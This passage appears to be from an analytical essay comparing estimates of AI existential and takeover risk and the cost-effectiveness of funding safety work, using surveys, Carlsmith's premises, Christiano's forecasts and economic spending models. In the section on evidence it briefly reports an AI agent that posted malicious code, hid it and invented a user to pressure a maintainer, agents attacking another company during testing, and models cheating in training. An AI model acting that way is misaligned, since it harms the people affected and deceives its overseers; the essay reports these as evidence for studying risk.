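| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk therefore depends heavily on how likely rapid progress is. If we treat these medians as one person's beliefs and ignore the scenarios in between, raising the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75% raises the risk by 2100 from 4% to 8%.

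The panel may underestimate how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a reason to give the rapid row more weight than the panel's dates suggest, though underestimating AI's abilities doesn't prove that the panel underestimates the danger.

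Estimates of AI risk depend as much on the size of the event as on the speed of progress. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least one event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. That number can be quoted as the chance of an AI disaster, but we can infer very little from it about existential catastrophe.

### The MIT study of 24 risks

A funder can't tell from an overall probability which danger to work on. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study connected with MIT, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 separate risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible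 to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030.

They did this for two scenarios. In one, companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI's risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average chance of a catastrophic outcome for five of the risks.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
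| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are higher than the forecasting panel's 1% by 2030, but they use a far lower threshold for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The forecasting panel's catastrophe would kill about 800 times as many people, and $100 billion is only about $12 for each person alive. An expert who expects AI-assisted cybercrime to become very expensive could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die.

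The choice of experts probably raised the numbers as well. The experts rated only risks in their own areas, where people tend to be most worried, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in AI risk may be less accurate than trained forecasters. We also can't add the rows together, because some risks overlap. An AI-designed virus could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 24 risks would be catastrophic.

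The study is most useful for comparing the risks. It gives some support to 80,000 Hours' view that concentrated power belongs near the top, beside misuse and loss of control. But the differences among the leading risks are small compared with the uncertainty. For example, the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) instead builds up an estimate of one kind of catastrophe from its parts. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the condition that the earlier ones hold:

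| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
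| This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. Both figures are several years old, but the table shows what kind of evidence should change them. If the events of 2026 raised each of the first two premises to 95%, the total would rise from 5% to about 9%, and it could not exceed 10% even if both were certain. On Carlsmith's numbers, faster progress alone therefore can't justify a very high estimate. A very high estimate would require evidence that alignment is harder than Carlsmith thought, or that people would be worse at stopping a system that had begun to seek power.

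This split has the same weakness as Vinding's eight steps, since the answer depends partly on how the author divides the argument. It still helps two people who disagree about the total find out which premise they disagree about.

Engineers have used similar methods for decades to estimate the chance of an accident at a nuclear plant. They trace the sequences of failures that could damage the core and combine the known failure rates of the parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is harder for AI. A neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways nobody listed. The paper recommends that assessors still trace the paths to harm, but place each probability in a broad band, such as one spanning an order of magnitude, and write down their assumptions. A band from 1% to 10%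 would cover both the original 5% and the updated 9%. It would also leave the cost of saving a life uncertain by a factor of ten, even before counting the uncertainty about what the work achieves.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board, according to an interview published that month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth and neither an ordinary person nor a president could stop them, any more than one person could stop the US military.

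A week later, Christiano said the risk of AI takeover over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the chance near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

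The events, periods and conditions behind these figures differ so much that nobody should put them on one scale without a label:

| Estimate | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025, misalignment without new safeguards | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar | Five years | about 17% (mean) |
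| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | By 2030 | 1% (median) |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | One year | about 10% |
| Christiano, 2026, no proactive steps by companies | AI takeover | Three years | near 50% |

Some of the gap between Christiano and the forecasting panel comes from their definitions, since a takeover might leave most people alive. But if half of all takeovers killed more than 10% of humanity, Christiano's figure for one year would imply a 5% chance of such a catastrophe, still five times the panel's estimate for a much longer period in its rapid scenario.

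Much of the remaining gap comes from timing. Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, unless the industry slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his 10% takeover estimate implies that superintelligence would lead to a takeover about 30% of the time. Someone who accepted that 30% but gave only a 3% chance of superintelligence within the year would put the takeover risk at about 1%.

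Christiano's change of mind is evidence, though weaker than it may seem. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) calls him a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so his alarm is more informative than a warning from a lifelong pessimist. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* already listed him at 46% in 2025, far above the survey median and well before this warning. The biggest change seems to be in how soon he expects the danger.

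Other researchers at AI companies have also given high figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These researchers have seen systems that outsiders haven't. But journalists repeat alarming numbers more often than reassuring ones, so public warnings can't replace a survey.

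### What a non-expert can infer

Someone who can't judge the technical arguments might average the experts' estimates, but the result depends heavily on the method. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration gave 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average of these is about 10%, while the geometric average, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. The ordinary average is right for someone who thinks that one group has the correct probability and that it is equally likely to be either one. The geometric average makes more sense if both groups are trying to measure the same thing and tend to be too high or too low by some multiple.

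Such wide disagreement is a good reason to distrust extreme confidence. If there were a simple proof that the risk is below 0.01%, or above 99%, more of the people who have spent years on the question would probably accept it. An outsider could reasonably settle on anything from 1% to a few tens of percent, and even 1% would be high enough to justify serious attention from governments.

The risk estimate would not be precise enough to rank causes. The hypothetical programme in the last section cost $5,000 per life saved at a 5% risk of catastrophe. It would cost $25,000 at a 1% risk, which is above GiveWell's range, and $1,000 at a 25% risk, which is below it. These figures are also only right if the programme removes the same fraction of the risk however large the risk is, which is probably not true.

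### Whether the problem can be solved

Extra work on alignment matters most when success is in doubt. People often give a high probability of catastrophe because they think alignment is extremely hard. If they are right, an extra year of research may accomplish little. Extra work would also accomplish little if alignment is easy, because companies would solve it anyway.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a risk of 50% has odds of 1. Suppose a project always lowers the odds of catastrophe by 1%, whatever they were to begin with. For a change that small, the probability falls by about

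0.01 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the original risk.

| Original risk | Fall in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.048 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 |

Raising the risk tenfold, from 5% to 50%, makes the work only about five times as valuable in this model. At a risk of 99.9%, the work is worth a tenth of what it is worth at 1%. The model is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether research changes the odds by the same factor at every level of risk. But it shows the danger of combining a pessimist's estimate of the risk with an optimist's estimate of how much research can reduce it.

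Christiano's position is between these extremes. Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Finding and fixing the ways models cheat in training should help for the next few generations of models, and the hope is that AI itself will then find the solution. If so, the most valuable research may be work that lets people check AI's alignment research, because they will have to decide whether to trust it.

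In the MIT study, experts thought pragmatic safeguards would lower the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by eight percentage points, or nearly half. Saeri and colleagues caution against treating this as a measure of tractability. They didn't ask how easy each risk was to reduce, different experts may have imagined different policies, and a risk that starts high has more room to fall. The eight points also cover everything that all companies and governments might do. A donor with $1 million can't fund all of this, and may not be able to fund any of the most important parts.

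### What the next dollar adds

The value of a grant also depends on how much work would happen without it. The earlier counts of people working on AI risk ranged from 1,100 to about 3,000. At NunoSempere's salary range of $70,000 to $150,000, their salaries would total $77 million to $450 million a year.

To see what this implies, suppose that each doubling of the year's budget removes 5% of the risk, a rule like the one in Hazem's calculation, and that the risk is 5%. The price of lowering it by 0.01 percentage points would then be:

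| Yearly spending already planned | Price of a 0.01-point reduction |
|---|---|
| $77 million | about $2 million |
| $450 million | about $12 million |
| $2 billion | about $55 million |

The last row uses an invented figure that also includes the money AI companies spend on making their models safe and reliable. Whether to count that money depends on whether the companies' work is a substitute for what the donor would fund. If a company would test its own models for dishonesty anyway, a grant for the same tests adds little. But a grant for an outside investigation that the company would rather avoid may add something new, however much the company spends.

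Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI complains in BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen* that much less money goes into safety than into making AI more capable. That is probably true, but it doesn't settle how much extra funding would reduce the risk, because a field can be small compared with the industry around it and still have more money than good projects to spend it on.

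A better argument for outside funding is that companies will spend less on safety than would be best for everyone. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down to work on safety bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to other people. This suggests donors should look for work with large public benefits and little commercial value, including research on how to regulate the companies.

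Government action can quickly change how much extra work reduces the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already out. If governments take over testing models, donor-funded tests may become redundant. But advice on writing the rules could become more valuable, because a small improvement in them would affect every large developer.

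### Evidence that safety work changes outcomes

The clearest example of influential safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano invented it at OpenAI, and companies now use versions of it widely. It has made models much better at following instructions. However, Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton regard it as a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for actually helping. The example shows that safety research can change how companies build AI, but we don't know whether this change has made a catastrophe less likely.

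Testing can also change decisions, because a company can't choose to withhold a dangerous model unless tests reveal the danger. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026 because of what it could do, and some forecasters took this as a sign that models had reached a dangerous level. It is very hard to say how much the delay reduced the risk, since other companies may soon have models of similar strength.

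The evidence that the problem remains unsolved is much better. Field describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a real software site, hid what it had done and invented a second user to put pressure on the human maintainer. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked another company during a security evaluation. Both cases involved capable systems from companies that employ many safety researchers.

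Incidents like these should raise most people's estimate of the risk, but they are weak evidence of how much good another dollar would do. We would expect them whether the field needs more money or the problem is so hard that more money won't help. A public failure also gives the company, its customers and its regulators strong reasons to pay for a remedy, which may leave less for a donor to do. To estimate the value of more funding, we would need to know what a particular extra project would have found or prevented that nobody else would have.

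Researchers could measure part of the effect of extra work. For example, they could give a new safety technique to some models and not to others, then count how often the models in each group cheat or hide their actions. If the technique came from a grant that no one else would have made, any reduction in cheating would be due to that extra money. They would still have to guess how much a reduction in cheating during tests lowers the chance that far more powerful systems take control.

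### Whether safety work could backfire

Earlier estimates included the chance that safety work does harm by making AI easier to sell. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more general argument in *AI Safety*. They accept that AI threatens humanity's existence and conclude that this threat makes many safety measures dangerous.

Their main example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher without preventing the fall, so giving it to her would turn a broken ankle into a death. The argument about AI has four premises:

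1. AI will fail badly at some point. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

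Making failures rarer postpones the first failure until AI is stronger, so it doesn't answer this argument. Suppose that without safety work, AI first fails when it can kill 10,000 people, and that with safety work, it either never fails or first fails when it can kill ten million. Safety work then lowers the expected number of deaths only if it has a better than 99.9% chance of preventing failure altogether. If the later failure would kill only 20,000, a chance above 50% is enough. Whether safety work reduces expected deaths therefore depends heavily on how steeply the damage rises with AI's power.

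Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety, unlike destruction, requires extreme precision. AI could help build the safeguards, but even if safety and danger were evenly matched, danger would sooner or later get ahead by chance.

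Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, and that the same fallible people would have to run the emergency measures. They concede that some measures might both make failure less likely and limit the damage, just as handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

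Holists object to judging everything by the first failure, because people may learn from it or the benefits of AI may outweigh it. In the best version of this objection, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city. If we can save only the village, we should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be the bigger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues respond that we can't be certain later AI disasters will happen anyway, and a small early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one. They accept that the right answer in such cases is complicated.

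This last reply seems to be the strongest objection to the argument. Refusing the chalk helps only if the early fall ends the climb or teaches the climber to be careful. AI companies compete with each other, so after a failure that killed 10,000 people, some of them might repair the fault and carry on, in which case humanity would have gained very little from those deaths.

The argument also leaves out how much time passes before a failure. If safety work cuts the chance of failure from 5% a year to 0.1%, the average wait for the first failure grows from 20 years to 1,000. Many generations could live in those extra centuries, and they would have time to find a better solution. The delay would be worth having even if, as Cappelen and colleagues might say, a worse disaster still came in the end. Most people would accept a treatment that gave them decades of good health even if they would eventually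 die of something worse.

Cappelen and colleagues note another limit to their argument. Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher may not make the fall worse. If AI will soon be able to kill everyone, as Christiano fears, there is less to gain from letting it fail early. They add that an AI could do worse than kill everyone, for example by torturing people forever, so the limit might not apply for someone mainly concerned with suffering.

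Even if the argument fails as a case against safety work in general, it is a good reason to look closely at what each project does. Training from human feedback is somewhat like chalk, since it helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. Limiting how powerful the models may become is more like persuading the climber to stay where she is. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view.

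Slowing down can also backfire. Constantin reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which could take six to twelve months. He worries that an adversary could otherwise steal the models or methods and get ahead while the leading companies slowed down for safety. A campaign for a pause that ignored security might let someone less careful take the lead.

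Rethink Priorities' default settings, under which any effect a project has is 70% likely to be good, show how much the chance of harm matters. If a project that goes wrong does three times as much harm as a successful one does good, the expected effect is negative:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

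## The case that counts only people alive today

Governments have their own method for valuing small reductions in people's risk of death, and it doesn't depend on any view about future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that this method already justifies much more spending on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They also think this is the argument a democracy can act on, because most voters would reject heavy sacrifices for people who don't exist yet.

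### The price of a small risk

The method relies on the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of saving one life in expectation. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure applies only to small risks spread over many people, so it doesn't imply that anyone would agree to die for that sum.

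Economists can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from what they do. People buy smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and they demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wages. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million per death prevented, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. A new road barrier passes the test if it saves lives for less than $11.8 million each.

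### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

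They propose a package of measures against all three dangers, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe kills five billion of at most nine billion people, each American has at least a five in nine chance of being among the dead. For 330 million Americans, the expected number of lives saved is:

0.001 × 5/9 × 330,000,000 ≈ 183,000

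Shulman and Thornley round down along the way and get 181,500. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Cost-benefit analysis gives less weight to benefits that arrive later, so they discount this by 7% a year for ten years:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The package therefore passes. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

Most of these choices make the package look worse than it might be. Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of the official range for the value of a life and the highest of the discount rates that American agencies use, and they assume the government pays everything at the start and benefits only at the end. The benefits are more than 20 times the costs with the main figure of $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3% and the 0.5-point cut that they consider a better estimate. The margin is smaller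 if the government values healthy years instead of lives. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion, barely more than the $400 billion ceiling. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers often cite for medical treatments, it would be worth about half the ceiling.

The estimate of 0.1 points is much less secure than the rest of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar. A reduction of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which does seem modest, but the 0.5 points they prefer would remove more than a quarter.

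### How little of it is for AI

Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence plans in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| A network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and waterways | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
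| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates but only about 3% of the package's cost. This could mean that AI work is the most cost-effective part of the package, or only that nobody in the early 2020s had a detailed plan for spending more on it.

The package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing. Shulman and Thornley point out that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile just for preventing pandemics like COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If the measures cut the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8%, they would be worth up to $32 billion a year, against a cost of about $30 billion. So citing the $646 billion as a finding about AI would be a mistake.

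We can use the same method to test the AI budget separately. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, a $10 billion budget is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. That is a very low threshold for anyone who takes AI risk seriously.

### Jones's spending rule

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it infected. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, so the comparison gives only a rough scale for spending on AI risk.

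The model describes one typical person with income y, who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The chance that AI kills everyone is δ(x), which falls as x rises. If that doesn't happen, the person enjoys a remaining life worth V. The discount factor β makes V count slightly less because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction that comes from consuming c. Spending one more dollar on safety costs the satisfaction from the last dollar of consumption, written u′(c). It also lowers the risk by −δ′(x), and each unit of risk avoided is worth βV. At the best level of spending these are equal:

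u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Multiplying both sides by x, dividing them by u′(c) × c, and then multiplying and dividing the right side by δ(x) gives the spending rule. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, then x ÷ c is the same as s ÷ (1 − s), and

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Risk is the chance of extinction that remains at that level of spending. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining life, measured in years of current consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, that value is about 180 years.

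For a rough lower estimate, Jones uses an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

So a country should spend about 1.8% of its income on the problem. By comparison, Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* puts American spending on climate change at 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve on which each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The spending share is so much higher than 1.8% mainly because effectiveness at that point on the curve is 0.275 rather than 0.01.

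Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Baseline | Changed to | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as in the baseline | – | – | 15.8% |
| Risk without any spending | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| | | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
| | | 80% | 12.5% |
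| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 20 | 10.2% |

More effective spending can lower the best share of GDP to spend, because the country needs less money to remove most of the removable risk. This happens when spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of that risk.

### When the best spending is zero

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values. The risk varied from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0 to 100%, the effect of spending a year's GDP from 0 to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

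The zeros come from runs in which even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

effect of a year's GDP × years × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. In the baseline it is 60%, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If the risk, the removable share or the effect of a year's GDP were a fifth as large, the product would be 0.6 and it would be best to spend nothing. All three can be close to zero in the simulations, so spending nothing can be best either because AI is nearly safe or because AI is dangerous and money doesn't help. When Jones lets the risk go as high as 10%, the share of runs in which spending nothing is best falls to 12.8%, and average spending rises to 20.7% of GDP.

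The 8.1% average isn't quite a recommendation either. Each run calculates the best share for someone who knows that run's inputs, but a government has to choose one share without knowing which inputs are right. The average of the best shares from all the runs may not be the best choice under that uncertainty.

These figures come from a March 2025 version, and later accounts agree with them. Jones's August 2025 slides give the same 8.1% and 33.1%. Jones then published the work as a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, whose abstract still states that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports an average slightly above 8% and zero spending in about a third of the scenarios.

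### Ten payments counted as one

The baseline nevertheless fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones estimates that even removing all the removable risk would be worth only 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year over ten years, well below the model's recommended 15.8%.

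The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model counts the risk reduction from ten years of payments as the benefit, but only one year's lost consumption as the cost. Counting all ten payments multiplies the cost by ten, which has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. The 1% baseline then gives the same answer as a 0.1% risk in Jones's original model, for which Jones says the best spending is zero. A risk of 5%, the median in the AI Impacts survey, would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year. In the simulations, where the risk never exceeds 2%, a rough calculation suggests that the best spending would become zero in more than four fifths of the runs.

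This undermines the headline percentages, but it doesn't show that governments should spend nothing, because the model is extremely pessimistic about small budgets. It starts from an assumption about how much a whole year's GDP would reduce the risk and draws a smooth curve from there back to zero. On that curve, the first 0.01-point cut in the risk costs the United States about $900 billion. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $40 billion per 0.01 points. If the risk is 1% and each doubling of a $450 million budget removes 5% of it, as in an earlier example, the same cut costs about $67 million. If either of the lower prices is roughly right, Jones's claim that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", as Gilson quotes it, could still be true. It would then depend on how effective the first few billion dollars are, and a model of spending on the scale of a whole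 economy is very little help in estimating that.

### What governments pay in practice

Governments do not always spend as much as the value of a statistical life implies. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) gives the example of asteroids, which could also destroy a country or the whole species. Chevalier estimates, generously, that the United States has spent $3 billion on deflecting them, and that this has lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the country over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's model implies a benchmark of $7.5 million for the same period.

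If more spending on asteroid defence would keep saving lives at $0.75 million each, the country should spend more. Chevalier doubts that a lack of public support explains the shortfall, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. People may find very small probabilities hard to judge, or they may not think of extinction as equal to the sum of everyone's deaths. Lashkari also raises the second possibility, which affects all these calculations because the official values of a life come from people's choices about risks to themselves, not about the end of humanity.

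Countries can also leave the work of preventing extinction to each other, because it protects everybody, including countries that paid nothing. A government that buys vaccines, by contrast, can give them to its own citizens first. Chevalier fears that some countries might even take more risks with AI while others restrain themselves. Shulman and Thornley see the shared benefit as a reason to cooperate. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worth buying for a group of countries that split the cost.

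### Government money and charity

A project can pass a government's cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of charity. It passes if Americans would gain more than they pay, and the test allows spending at least $7 million for each American life saved. Top global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so a donor who cares equally about people everywhere has a much stricter standard.

To compare the two fairly, we have to count lives worldwide. If a catastrophe kills five billion people, a 0.1-point cut in its probability saves five million lives in expectation:

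| Spending | Cut in the risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion package | 0.1 points | 5 million | $80,000 |
| $400 billion package | 0.5 points | 25 million | $16,000 |
| $400 billion package | 1.6 points | 80 million | $5,000 |
| $10 billion AI budget | 0.0015 points | 75,000 | about $130,000 |
| $10 billion AI budget | 0.04 points | 2 million | $5,000 |

The charities outperform the whole package by a factor of three if it reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points, and by a factor of sixteen if it reduces risk by 0.1. To match them, the package would have to remove 1.6 of the 1.85 points of risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade, which isn't credible.

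The AI budget has a better chance. It would match the charities if it cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.04 percentage points. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is about 1% per decade, so the budget would have to remove 4% of the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1% per decade, it would have to remove 40%. The evidence on safety work doesn't show whether $10 billion could do either.

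If the AI budget reduces the risk by between 0.0015 and 0.04 points, it is a good buy for the American government but a worse buy than malaria nets for a donor. The upper end of that range is about 26 times the lower end. This ratio is smaller than the ratio of $7 million to $5,000 because the government's test excludes more than nine tenths of the people the budget would save.

The same limits can be written as prices. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, a 0.01-point cut passes the government's test if it costs less than about $65 billion, and beats the charities if it costs less than $2.5 billion:

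| Assumption about what money achieves | Price of a 0.01-point cut | Passes the government's test? | Beats $5,000 per life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, first dollars | about $900 billion | No | No |
| Package, 0.1 points | $40 billion | Yes | No |
| Package, 0.5 points | $8 billion | Yes | No |
| 5% of a 1% risk removed per doubling of a $450 million budget | about $67 million | Yes | Yes |

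The catastrophe Jones considers kills everyone, and assuming this would raise both limits by less than a factor of two. Someone who accepts every moral assumption in these calculations can therefore reach any of the three conclusions, depending on what they think the money would achieve.

The comparison with charities also doesn't hold at large scale. Spending $400 billion on malaria nets couldn't save a life for every $5,000, because that would mean saving 80 million lives, far more than malaria would kill in a decade. The $5,000 standard therefore suits individual donors better than rich governments.

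Donors can also try to influence government spending. Suppose the $10 billion AI budget would cut the risk by only 0.004 points, a tenth of the cut needed to match the charities, and a $1 million campaign raises the chance that a government adopts it by one in a thousand. The campaign then saves 200 lives in expectation, at a cost to the donor of $5,000 each. It also redirects an expected $10 million of public money. If that money would otherwise have gone to road safety at $7 million a life, one or two lives are lost. If it would have gone to foreign aid as effective as the best charities, 2,000 lives are lost, and the campaign does far more harm than good. So the government's test matters to donors mainly when they are deciding what to lobby for, and they need to know what the public money would otherwise fund.

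### What the sums leave out

Some of the omissions make the package look worse than it is. The $80,000 figure ignores the smaller disasters that the package's pandemic measures would also prevent. It is also an average over many projects, so the best of them must cost less per life saved and the worst must cost more.

Counting lives instead of years of life slightly understates how much good the charities do. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that preventing a catastrophe would give each American saved a little over 40 more years, while a small child who survives malaria may have 60 or more. Counting years instead would raise the AI budget's target from 0.04 to nearly 0.06 points.

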